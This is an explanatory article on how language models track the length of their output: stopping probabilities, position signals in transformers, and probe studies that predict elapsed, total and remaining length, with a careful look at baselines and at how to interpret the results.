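# How language models track the length of what they write

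## What must a model keep track of to stop at the right length?

A large language model is a neural network that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It predicts the next token from the text so far, adds it to the text, and repeats. No separate component sets the length of an answer, but chatbots usually finish at a sensible place, and a request for a short reply or a 500-word essay changes the length roughly as the user wanted. Engineers who run many requests on shared hardware study this to forecast when each request will finish. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, study it to find out whether a model carries information about text it has not yet written. Length is useful for this because it is easy to count.

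### How an answer ends

A model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can write, includes an end-of-sequence token that readers never see. When the model emits this token, the software running the model stops generation. At every step, the model computes a probability for the end-of-sequence token in the same way as it does for "the", "however" and every other token.

That computation runs through vectors. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token position carries a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which starts as a code for the token itself and changes from layer to layer. Each layer makes two additions to it. An attention module brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what has already arrived at the position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding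 AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the update as a plain sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Because every layer adds to the same running vector, researchers call it the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores each token v in the vocabulary by multiplying the final vector h with a learned vector u_v and adding a constant c_v, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

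P(next token is v) = exp(u_v · h + c_v) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

The chance of stopping at each step depends on one vector, the final hidden state at the current position. If a model is more likely to stop after 200 words than after 20, that vector must differ between the two cases. The model could keep a counter that increases as the text grows, but it doesn't have to, because attention gives it access to the whole text and it could work out how far along it is again at every step.

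A model could track several quantities to stop at the right length, and evidence that it tracks one is often weak evidence that it tracks another. The table gives the value of each quantity when the model has written 30 tokens of an answer that turns out to be 100 tokens long.

| Quantity | Value after token 30 | Becomes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed length, t | 30 | as soon as each token appears |
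| Total length, T | 100 | when the end-of-sequence token appears |
| Remaining length, T − t | 70 | when the end-of-sequence token appears |
| Length target | whatever the prompt asks for, say 80 words | before the first token |

While a model is writing, the elapsed length is fixed, but the total and remaining lengths are not. The software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield 80 tokens on one run and 130 on the next. A hidden state can therefore hold at most an estimate of the total or remaining length. *OUTLETS* (2026), a paper on predicting output length, distinguishes forecasts made before the first output token, when the remaining and total lengths are equal, from forecasts made during writing, which may change with each new token. To meet a length target, a model could compare the target with the elapsed length, or it could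 track the remaining length without ever representing the elapsed length.

### The stopping formula

Write p_t for the chance that the model emits the end-of-sequence token at step t, given that it has not done so earlier. Count that token as the last one of the response, so that "ending at step t" means T = t. For this to happen the model has to pass every earlier step without stopping and then stop:

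P(T = t) = p_t × (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_(t−1))

In a model that writes from left to right, the chance of stopping also depends on the words written so far, so p_t is the average of that chance over all texts still unfinished at step t.

Survival analysis uses the same formula, with p_t as the hazard, the risk of dying now for someone who has lived until now. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui, 2026) applies it to models that fill in masked positions in any order and therefore need a length before they start. The method runs the model once over a fully masked sequence that is longer than needed, treats the end-of-sequence probability at each position as a hazard, and uses the mean of the resulting length distribution as the output length. This made decoding roughly three to seven times faster, with no measurable loss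 of accuracy.

Now suppose that p_t is always 0.01. The mean length is 1/0.01 = 100 tokens, but the standard deviation is √0.99/0.01, or about 99.5 tokens. Only about 8% of outputs end between 90 and 110 tokens, while about 10% end within the first 10 and 13% run past 200. The most probable single length is one token. The expected number of tokens still to come is always 100, even after the model has written 300.

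Reliable length therefore needs a stopping probability that changes as the text proceeds. A single increase at about the right step is enough to keep most outputs within a narrow range. If p_t is zero for the first 89 steps and 0.1 from then on, the mean is 99 tokens, the standard deviation falls to about 9.5, and 89% of outputs land between 90 and 110. Stricter control requires more detailed information. To end at every length from 90 to 110 equally often and never outside that range, a model needs p_t = 1/(111 − t) from step 90 onwards: 1/21 at step 90, 1/11 at step 100, and 1 at step 110. The denominator is the number of permitted steps left, so a model that behaved this way would have to represent something equivalent to that number.

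Stopping eventually is a much weaker requirement than stopping at the right length. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) showed in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that if the hidden states stay within a bounded size, the end-of-sequence probability stays above some constant ξ greater than zero. The chance of writing more than t tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)^t, which approaches zero as t grows. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that transformer language models end with probability 1. But if ξ is one in a million, answers could still average a million tokens.

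Du and colleagues also built toy networks that track length but use it poorly. In one, the hidden state is exactly the step number, t, and the stopping probability is 1/(e^t + 1), so the network becomes less likely to stop as the output grows. It ends in about 70% of runs and otherwise continues forever. In another, the hidden state is the logarithm of t and the stopping probability is 1/(t + 1), which falls slowly enough that the network is certain to end, although the formula still gives an infinite mean length.

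When a model stops also depends on how the software chooses tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a stopping probability of 1% would practically never produce a stop. Other common methods draw at random from a shortlist of the most probable tokens. Welleck and colleagues proved that with any such method a model can write for ever, even if its own probabilities rule this out, because the end-of-sequence token may miss the shortlist at every step. In their experiments, trained recurrent models produced outputs far longer than any training text. One remedy they proposed was to always keep the end-of-sequence token on the shortlist. With an ordinary shortlist, a model can stop at the right point only if the end-of-sequence token becomes probable enough there, relative to the alternatives, to be included.

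### Three kinds of limit

The model processes a length instruction, such as "answer in 100 words", like any other text in the prompt, so the instruction can affect the hidden states, and through them the stopping probability, at every later step. A token budget written into the prompt works the same way. Nothing enforces either one, and models often miss such targets.

A cutoff is a token limit set in the serving software, say 1,024, at which the software truncates the output, even mid-sentence. Unless someone also includes the limit in the prompt, it cannot affect the model's hidden states, and the model computes its 1,023rd token exactly as it would without a cutoff. An answer truncated this way is not evidence that the model can keep to a length.

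The context window is the largest number of tokens, prompt and output together, that the model can process at once. With a window of 8,000 tokens, a prompt of 7,500 leaves room for 500 tokens of output. This room shrinks as the prompt or conversation grows, though users sometimes mistake the window for a limit on the answer alone.

Cutoffs also distort measurements. If the constant-probability model is truncated at 200 tokens, the 13% of outputs that would have run longer have no known total length, only a lower bound. Discarding them lowers the measured mean to 69 tokens, although the model's true mean is 100. Researchers commonly discard such outputs anyway, because they can't calculate the remaining length without the total length T. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), for instance, discarded every run that reached 1,024 tokens in *How Much is Left?*. Such results describe only answers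 that finished on their own, and don't show what happens inside a model whose answer is about to exceed the limit.

### Stopping without counting

When a model is asked to name the planets in order from the sun, its chance of stopping should be close to zero after "Saturn, Uranus" and high after "Neptune". The stopping probability changes sharply at the right place without the model counting tokens or estimating how many are left. The same holds when a proof reaches its conclusion or a letter reaches its signature. For most everyday requests, the length of the answer may be a by-product of the content.

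Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, studied an artificial language in which a string's content determines exactly when it may end. The strings consist of nested brackets of two types, and a string may end only when every open bracket has been closed. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and found that the hidden states formed clusters according to which brackets were still open. A linear classifier could tell from the hidden state alone whether the string was allowed to end, with perfect accuracy at the lengths used in training. For networks trained with the end-of-sequence token, it still reached 90 to 97% accuracy on strings about ten times longer.

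But brackets can all be closed many times in the course of a string, and the training strings were long (88 to 116 symbols in the simplest version of the task), so the content alone did not determine where they ended. In the networks that had to predict the end-of-sequence token, each cluster was stretched out according to position in the string. This effect was much weaker in networks trained without that token. Newman and colleagues suggest that the networks tracked position because they needed it to predict the ending. On the longer strings, networks trained with the token were worse at choosing the correct closing bracket, scoring 0.60 to 0.68 against 0.86 to 0.98 for those trained without it. These are tiny networks trained on an invented language, so the result is weak evidence about how often a chatbot relies on position. It does show that a network can represent both kinds of information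 at once, and that the need to predict an ending can encourage a network to track position.

When a model is asked for 100 words on the French Revolution, the subject doesn't determine where to stop, but the model still may not need to count words. It could convert the target into an amount of content at the outset, perhaps five sentences of ordinary length, and stop when it has written them. Its answers would be roughly the right length, but would miss the target whenever the sentences were longer than usual. Roughly meeting a target is therefore poor evidence that a model counts. Measurements inside the model are ambiguous in the same way. A signal that falls steadily as an answer nears its end could be an estimate of the remaining tokens, or it could track which parts of the question are still unanswered.

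### What a probe's error means

The usual tool for looking inside is the probe, a small predictor that learns to read some property from a model's hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe for length computes

predicted length = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to responses of known length. Fresh responses then serve as the test, and the score is usually the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss in tokens.

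That score means little without something to compare it to. Belinkov (2021) makes this point in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, using an imaginary probe that scores 87.8. For length, an obvious comparison is a predictor that ignores the hidden state and always gives the same number. When the score is mean absolute error, the best such number is the median. In the constant-probability model, this guess misses by 69 tokens on average, and no probe could predict the remaining length better, because its distribution is the same at every token. On a set of answers spread evenly between 95 and 105 tokens, the median misses the total length by less than 3 on average. A probe with an average error of 20 tokens would therefore do much better than the median on a set as varied as the first, but much worse on the second.

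To show that the model represents something about what is still to come, a probe for remaining length must also beat a predictor that is given the elapsed length and the typical total. On those same answers of 95 to 105 tokens, a constant guess would miss the remaining length by about 25 tokens on average. A probe that reads only the elapsed length can subtract it from 100 and miss by less than 3, yet the only information it takes from the hidden state is about the past.

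Other controls check how much of the result comes from the probe itself. A flexible probe can memorise its training examples, so Belinkov recommends baselines such as a probe on a network with random weights, and describes control tasks that measure how well the probe does on shuffled labels. Linear probes tend to do better on this test than more complex ones. Barez and colleagues add that a sufficiently complex probe may compute the property itself from other features, so its success shows only that the length can be worked out from the hidden state. A linear probe is less able to do this, but it can still rely on something that merely correlates with length, such as the kind of question in the prompt.

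### Readable and used

A probe that passes all of these tests shows that length is readable from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Under the softmax formula, if the final hidden state contains a count in a direction orthogonal to every vector u_v, a probe could read the count perfectly even though it had no effect on any token's probability, including that of the end-of-sequence token. Earlier layers have more room for unused information, which Barez and colleagues describe as left over from earlier processing, still present in the vector but never used again. A probe's failure also proves little. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a property may be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

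Some disagreements in this field are about wording, such as when to say that a model "plans." In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say that a model plans its response when a probe can predict a general property of the response, such as its length, from the hidden states of the prompt. But a plan in the everyday sense guides what someone then does, and a probe cannot show that the information it finds guides what the model writes. For this reason, Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word when describing their own probe results.

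To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the hidden state and watch the output. Amnesic probing erases the information by subtracting each hidden state's component along the probe's direction w. If the model then stops at the wrong places, the erased information probably mattered. If the stopping points don't change, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Activation patching copies the component from one run into another. If researchers copy the part of the hidden state that encodes "nearly finished" into an answer that has barely begun, and the answer ends early, the copied part was enough to cause the ending.

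Steering is the simplest intervention and the commonest. The researcher picks a direction v, for instance the average hidden state in long answers minus the average in short ones, or the weights of a probe, and adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

steered state = h + α v

The number α sets the strength and sign of the steering. If outputs grow steadily longer as α rises, the direction can influence length, which a probe cannot show. This doesn't establish that the model uses the direction when it isn't being steered. A vector that lowers the score of the end-of-sequence token would lengthen every answer without representing an estimate of anything, and a strong enough push in an arbitrary direction may damage the text so badly that it never reaches a natural end. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can change several features at once and act through unintended pathways. A convincing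 steering result therefore needs a comparison with random vectors of the same size and a check that the text is still coherent.

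## Do models track how much they have already written?

Elapsed length is the easiest of these quantities to track, because the tokens to be counted already exist. Researchers looked for such a count before transformers became standard. In *Why Neural Translations Are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) studied how recurrent translation networks come to stop at about the right place. These networks read a sentence word by word into a fixed-size memory, then write the translation from that memory.

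The first experiment used a toy network that copied strings made from two letters. One value in its memory fell by a roughly constant amount with each letter the network read and rose again with each letter it wrote. The network stopped when the value was back near its starting point. During writing, the value measured how many letters were left, not how many had been written. In full-sized translation networks, a group of units tracked length together.

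A recurrent network of this kind receives no step number as input, so it must have learned to keep any count found in its memory. A transformer can get its position in a text in other ways, so a successful probe is weaker evidence that it has learned to count.

### Reading the step number from a transformer

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, studied this question in models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. The models had to shorten a sentence by leaving out its less important words. The researchers compared three prompts. One gave no length, one gave the number of tokens to delete, and a third, which they call priming, also gave the length of the source sentence and the number of tokens to keep.

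Whenever a model wrote its nth token, the researchers saved its internal vectors together with the number n. They then trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons to predict n from one saved vector. The vectors came from four places in a layer: the output of the attention module, the residual stream after adding that output, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP.

The score is R², the share of the variation in n that the probe accounts for:

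R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Always guessing the mean gives an R² of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. If the steps are spread evenly from 1 to 20, their standard deviation is about 5.8, so an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of 0.6 tokens and an R² of 0.90 means a typical error of 1.8 tokens. The scores below are for the prompt that doesn't specify a length.

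| Model | Attention output, layer 2 | Attention output, last layer | MLP output, layer 2 | Residual stream after attention, layer 1 | Residual stream after MLP, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

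The step number is easiest to read from the attention output of the second layer. Model size makes little difference, and neither does storing the weights at lower numerical precision.

The first-layer vector on which the probe scored near zero must already have contained the step number. The model computes the residual stream after the first MLP entirely from that vector, and the probe scores 0.84 or more there. Moon and colleagues instead conclude from the near-zero scores that the initial embeddings, the codes for the tokens themselves, do not effectively contain length information. The probe probably failed because the large differences between one token's embedding and another's obscured the step number.

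Including a target length in the prompt did not consistently raise the probes' scores, as one might expect it to if they were reading a count that the model keeps in order to hit a target. In the second-layer attention output, the score for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.95 without a length to 0.99 with priming, but the score for Phi-3.5-mini fell from 0.96 to 0.73, and most of the others changed by 0.02 or less. After fine-tuning on the summarization data, Llama-2-13B scored 0.99 with all three prompts, including the one that gives no length.

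The prompt made more difference to individual units. Moon and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 5,120 units in Llama-2-13B's second-layer attention output. Without a length in the prompt, the best unit reached an R² of 0.11. With priming, the best reached 0.38, which still means a typical error only about a fifth smaller than that from always guessing the mean. The step number is therefore spread over many units, as it was in the translation networks. The three best units with priming were also the three best after fine-tuning, whichever prompt the researchers used.

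This shift is the most suggestive part of the probing results, since there is no obvious reason why a plain position signal would move to other units when the prompt mentions a length. Multiplying the values of such units also changed the length of the summaries in some models. But the scores for the three prompts aren't strictly comparable, because R² depends on how widely the steps vary and the prompts produced different summaries. All the scores also need caution because the researchers split their data at random, 90% for training and 10% for validation. If vectors from the same summary ended up in both sets, training on some of them could have improved the probe's score on the others.

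### Where position comes from

The larger difficulty is that a transformer needs information about the order of its tokens for reasons unrelated to length. An attention module has several heads. At each position, a head forms a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position it can attend to. The softmax function turns these dot products into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. The dot product itself does not depend on token order, so designers usually add a position encoding.

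An absolute position encoding adds a different vector to the token embedding at each position. GPT-3 used learned vectors. In a model with this kind of encoding, the input at position 57 already identifies that position, so a probe that finds the number is recovering information the designers built into the input.

Relative encodings make the attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to that distance. Rotary encoding, which current Llama and Qwen models use, rotates the query at position t by an angle tθ and the key at position i by iθ, so their dot product depends on the positions only through the difference t − i.

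A relative encoding can still reveal the step number if the text contains a fixed landmark. All three summarization prompts end in the words "tokens would be:". If a head attends to that final colon, its attention weight can vary with the distance back to the colon, which is the number of tokens written so far. A probe could then predict the step number very well even if the model keeps no count of its output.

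Language models can learn where each token falls in a text even without a position encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with no position encoding. The largest had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10, close to the 13.05 of a model with learned encodings. The researchers then trained a two-layer probe on each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. The probe did no better than chance at the first layer, but it could predict position within four layers, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as on the model with learned encodings. It was more accurate for tokens early in a sequence than for later ones.

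Haviv and colleagues suggest that the position information comes from the causal mask, the rule that each position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The number of positions a token can attend to therefore equals its own position, so a token at position 500 can attend to 500. To test this, they trained models that fill in masked words and can attend in both directions. These models did far worse without a position encoding, with a perplexity of 147 compared with about 4 when they had one. This supports the explanation but doesn't show how a model turns the number of visible tokens into something a probe can read.

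### A worked example: weight 1/t

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that a single attention head and an MLP are enough. Their construction has three steps:

1. The head gives every token the same key. All scores at a position are then equal, and the softmax gives each of the t visible tokens a weight of 1/t.
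2. The value is 1 for the special token that marks the start of the text and 0 for every other token. The weighted average is therefore (1/t) × 1 + (1/t) × 0 + … = 1/t.
3. The MLP converts 1/t into t.

Here t counts from the start of the whole text, with the start token as position 1. The start token is essential because its value differs from the others. If every value were the same, the average would be the same at every position, however many tokens it covered. *StableMask* (2024) and *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) both point out that a transformer without position encodings, given a sequence of identical tokens, computes identical vectors at every position.

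The signal is strong at first and then fades quickly:

| Position t | Weight on the start token | Change at the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | −0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | −0.000099 |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | −0.000001 |

The weight falls from 0.100 to 0.091 between positions 10 and 11, but only from 0.001000 to 0.000999 between positions 1,000 and 1,001. From position t to the next, it falls by 1/(t(t + 1)), or roughly 1/t², so a small error ε in the weight becomes an error of about t²ε in the estimated position. If ε is 0.0001, the estimate is off by about a hundredth of a token at position 10 and about 100 tokens at position 1,000. This would fit the loss of accuracy that Haviv and colleagues saw later in the sequence.

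This is a poor way to count the tokens of an answer that follows a long prompt. After 990 tokens of prompt, the tenth and eleventh tokens of the answer are at positions 1,000 and 1,001, where the weight hardly changes. A head could do much better by giving the value 1 to every token of the answer and 0 to every token of the prompt. Its output would then be 10/1,000 = 0.0100 at the tenth token and 11/1,001 = 0.0110 at the eleventh, a change nearly a thousand times as large. But the model would first have to distinguish its answer from the prompt, then correct for the prompt's length.

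The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns and found that their trained models without positional encodings most resembled models with a relative encoding. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes that the position information comes instead from the similarity of nearby embeddings.

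The causal mask also reveals absolute position in models with rotary encoding. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) fitted the attention scores of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with a separate value for every distance between tokens, then measured how much more variation absolute position could explain. In Llama-3.2-3B, it explained a further 30% for the first five positions, 8% for the next seven, and less than 1% between positions 100 and 200. Switching off the causal mask reduced the average effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size.

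The rest of the effect came from the residual stream, and part of that came from the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same in every prompt that opens with the same start token. This makes it a fixed reference point for all later positions. Replacing its embedding removed 40% of the remaining effect at the first five positions.

Ruscio and colleagues measured attention scores, so their figures do not limit what a probe could read from hidden states. The figures do suggest that this particular leak is weak by the time a model begins to answer a prompt of ordinary length.

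### Separating position, tokens and words

Absolute position alone is unlikely to explain a score of 0.99 in the summarization experiment, because the source sentences, and therefore the prompts, differ in length. If steps are spread evenly from 1 to 20, as before, and prompt lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 tokens, a linear predictor that used only absolute position would reach an R² of about 0.25. The probes must have used some information about where the answer began.

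The model could still use its distance from the colon, which a relative position encoding supplies without any counting. It could also use its place in the source. A sentence shortened by deletion keeps its words in their original order, so the point the model is copying from also indicates how much of the summary it has written. Moon and colleagues report no control for absolute position, and their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

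Merzouk and colleagues trained versions of their remaining-length probe on labels shuffled across a batch of examples or within each answer, and these did far worse than the real probe. This control shows that the probe depends on a real link between vectors and labels, but a position signal has that link too, so the control can't show which quantity the probe tracks. An experiment that separates the three candidates has to change one quantity while holding another fixed. The table shows how a reading should change depending on which of the three it tracks.

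| Change to the text | Absolute position | Tokens since the answer began | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 50 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt | up 50 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Replace 20 one-token words in the answer with 20 two-token words | up 20 | up 20 | unchanged |
| Move the first 30 tokens of the answer into the prompt, leaving the order of the text the same | unchanged | down 30 | down by the number of words moved |

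To make adding text to the prompt a fair test, the researcher should train the probe on prompts of one fixed length and then use it, unchanged, on longer ones. If every training prompt has 100 tokens, a probe that has learned to subtract 100 from the absolute position will predict 70 at the 20th token of an answer to a 150-token prompt, while a probe that reads the elapsed length will predict 20. A probe trained on prompts of many lengths could learn to subtract each prompt's length from the absolute position, so it would also predict 20 without reading the elapsed length.

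Moving the boundary between prompt and answer tests whether the model treats its own output differently from text it has only read. If the boundary moves 30 tokens later and the probe's reading falls by exactly 30, the probe could still be measuring distance from the marker where the answer begins. This hardly matters for counting tokens, since the distance equals the count. It matters for the claim that the model has learned to track length, because a transformer with the same design and random weights also has a causal mask and a position encoding. If a probe on that untrained network did nearly as well, the high score would be weak evidence about what training had added.

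Word counts need a separate test because length instructions usually give a number of words, while the model processes tokens. In prose that averages 1.3 tokens per word, 130 tokens make about 100 words, so the token count alone often gives a nearly correct word count. A probe for word count therefore has to be more accurate than a predictor based on the token count, on texts where the ratio varies, such as passages full of long names or numbers. Models can also track other units, such as the characters in the current line.

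The distinction also bears on an apparent disagreement. Moon and colleagues conclude that models have learned robust internal mechanisms for controlling length, but Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, a paper on training models to meet word targets, attribute missed targets to "the absence of an internal representation of length." A model could have a step number that a probe can read to within a token and still control its word count poorly, because it would also have to convert tokens into words, compare the result with the target and raise the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the right moment.

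## Can the length still to come be read from a model's internal state?

At the last token of the prompt, the model has written none of its answer. If a probe can predict the answer's total length from the hidden state at this point, the prediction must rely on the prompt or on something the model has computed from it, not on the length written so far. That makes the end of the prompt the cleanest place to look for information about text the model has yet to write.

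### Before the first token

Dong and colleagues looked for information about an answer's length in the prompt's hidden states. They studied four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and the base models behind them. A base model has only learned to continue text, whereas a chat model has also been trained to answer requests. The questions came from UltraChat and AlpacaEval, two collections of general instructions. For each question, the researchers saved the prompt's hidden states, let the model answer with greedy decoding and counted the tokens in the answer. They then trained a network with one hidden layer to predict that count from the saved states, trying states from different layers of the model and varying the network's hidden layer from 1 to 1,024 units.

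The predictions for the chat models clustered around the true lengths, while those for the base models rose with the true lengths but followed them less closely. Dong and colleagues suggest that chat training strengthens the information about length. Some of the difference could also come from the prompt, because the base models needed a different one, with sample questions and answers that each end in a written marker.

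A probe trained on one collection of questions also worked on the other, with lower accuracy but still strong correlations. Within each of four model families, with sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes did better on larger models, but size did not reliably predict how well they did across families.

The probes gained little from more than about 16 hidden units, and they predicted length best from the model's middle layers. Predictions from the early layers were poor, which suggests that the probes needed more than the individual words of the prompt. But the middle layers also encode the type of question, and that alone may be enough to predict length fairly well.

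Dong and colleagues scored the probes by correlation, which measures whether longer answers get higher predictions. If every prediction were 200 tokens too high, the correlation could still be perfect. The probes scored well above the models' own stated estimates, but these results apply only to greedy decoding, which gives each prompt a single fixed answer.

Merzouk and colleagues used linear probes, sampled the answers at random and measured the errors in tokens. The main experiments covered three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, on seven datasets:

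- Count and Countdown ask the model to count up to a number n or down from it, with n between 0 and 300.
- GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.
- MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions, which the model answers step by step.
- OpenThoughts-1k contains problems that call for long reasoning.
- TriviaQA contains short factual questions.

At the end of the prompt, the probe predicted the answer's total length from the hidden states of all layers, joined into one vector. Merzouk and colleagues mainly compared it with always guessing the median length of the test answers themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, they also compared it with a regression on the prompt's length and the words in it.

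| Prediction of total length from the prompt | Mean absolute error, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant median | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Length and words together | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 42.3 |

The surface features account for 8.2 tokens of the probe's 16.4-token improvement over the median. The other half must come from something this regression misses, but that need not be an estimate of length. If the hidden state encoded how many steps a problem takes, a linear probe could convert steps into tokens by multiplying.

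The probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset that the researchers tested, which did not include Mistral on TriviaQA. On the five datasets in ordinary language, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the median's. On Countdown, where n fixes the length, the probe's error for Llama was 5.3 tokens, compared with 150.2 for the median. In a single run on GSM8K with the larger Qwen3-32B, the probe's error was 49.5 tokens, compared with 69.9 for the median, so the information is not limited to small models.

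### How much of the error is chance?

Part of the probe's error is unavoidable because sampling produces answers of different lengths to the same prompt. To measure this spread, Merzouk and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each GSM8K test problem ten more times. On average, an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens, which slightly overstates the spread because a median of nine answers is itself uncertain. Including the answer in its own median gives 30.0 tokens, which understates the spread. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens is therefore about 1.2 to 1.4 times the error that chance alone would cause.

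Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, measured the spread in answer length more thoroughly. They had Qwen3-32B answer each of 300 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, 200 times. For the median prompt, the standard deviation was 14.5% of the mean length. It would be about 100% if the model had the same chance of stopping at every step. For one prompt whose answers averaged 1,946 tokens, the chance of stopping rose from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over about 350 steps.

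If the lengths for one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best single guess is the mean, and even that guess misses by

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

on average. The standard deviations averaged 162.3 tokens, which puts the lowest possible error at 129.5. The best predictor missed by 168.1. It was a small network that took the last prompt token's hidden states from every layer. Most of the alternatives, some of them much more elaborate, scored between 169 and 193. Shi and colleagues conclude that random sampling contributes most of the error and that the design of the predictor matters little.

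This doesn't mean that the predictors locate each prompt's typical length well. Shi and colleagues treat the gap of 38.6 tokens between 168.1 and 129.5 as the most by which the best predictor could miss the prompts' mean lengths, on average. But their own inequality makes it the least:

error of the predictor ≤ lowest possible error + average miss of the mean length

The average miss could be much larger than 38.6, because a guess that is too high for most samples is also closer to the longest ones. If σ were 162.3 for every prompt, a predictor that missed every mean by about 129 tokens would still score only 168. The same caution applies to the GSM8K probe, because its error is also not far above the spread.

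Researchers disagree about the shape of these distributions. Shi and colleagues found them close to normal, with a slightly longer right tail. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) treats them as heavy-tailed, meaning that very long answers are more common than a normal distribution implies. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) proposes predicting a whole distribution for each request. Whatever the shape, a server that reserves memory needs to allow for rare long answers.

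### While the model is writing

Once the answer has begun, the hidden state may contain new information, such as how much of a calculation is finished. Merzouk and colleagues compared three ways to predict the remaining length at every token:

- The constant median gives the same number everywhere.
- The exact countdown takes the probe's estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written, stopping at zero. It uses no later hidden state.
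- The remaining-length probe applies one linear formula to the current hidden state. It doesn't receive the token's position as a separate input.

They illustrate the difference with a four-token answer to the question "How old is the son?" The end-of-sequence token counts as one of the tokens still to come.

| | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | After token 4 | Mean absolute error |
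|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True remaining length | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Constant median | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Exact countdown | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Remaining-length probe | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

The countdown starts 5 tokens too high and falls at the right rate, so it stays 5 tokens too high. The probe's errors are 2, 0, 2 and 0 tokens, an average of 1.0. The probe makes a new prediction at each position, so its estimate can rise even though the true number can only fall. Here it rises from 3 to 4 between the second and third tokens.

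The numbers in this example are invented. The measured errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens, show a less consistent advantage:

| Dataset | Constant median | Exact countdown | Remaining-length probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The probe beat the median in all 20 combinations across the three models. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of them and did worse by more than one token in 5. Merzouk and colleagues infer that in most cases the estimate available at the end of the prompt is revised as the model writes.

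Elapsed length could produce some of this advantage. Suppose that half of the answers are 100 tokens long and half are 200, and that nothing in the prompt shows which will occur. The prompt-end probe might then predict 150. At token 120, the countdown gives 30 tokens left, but any answer still running must be a long one, with 80 left. A probe that reads only the elapsed length, and nothing about the answer's content, can learn this from the training answers. Its average error over all tokens would be about 33, compared with about 46 for the countdown.

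The shuffled-label controls also suggest that much of the probe's accuracy comes from tracking progress through the answer. A probe trained on labels shuffled within each answer could learn the answer's average remaining length, but not how the remaining length falls from token to token. It missed by 67.6 tokens on GSM8K, hardly better than predicting the median, while the normal probe in the same run missed by 34.5. To show that the hidden state contains more than this progress, the probe would have to beat a predictor that combines the prompt-end estimate with the elapsed length.

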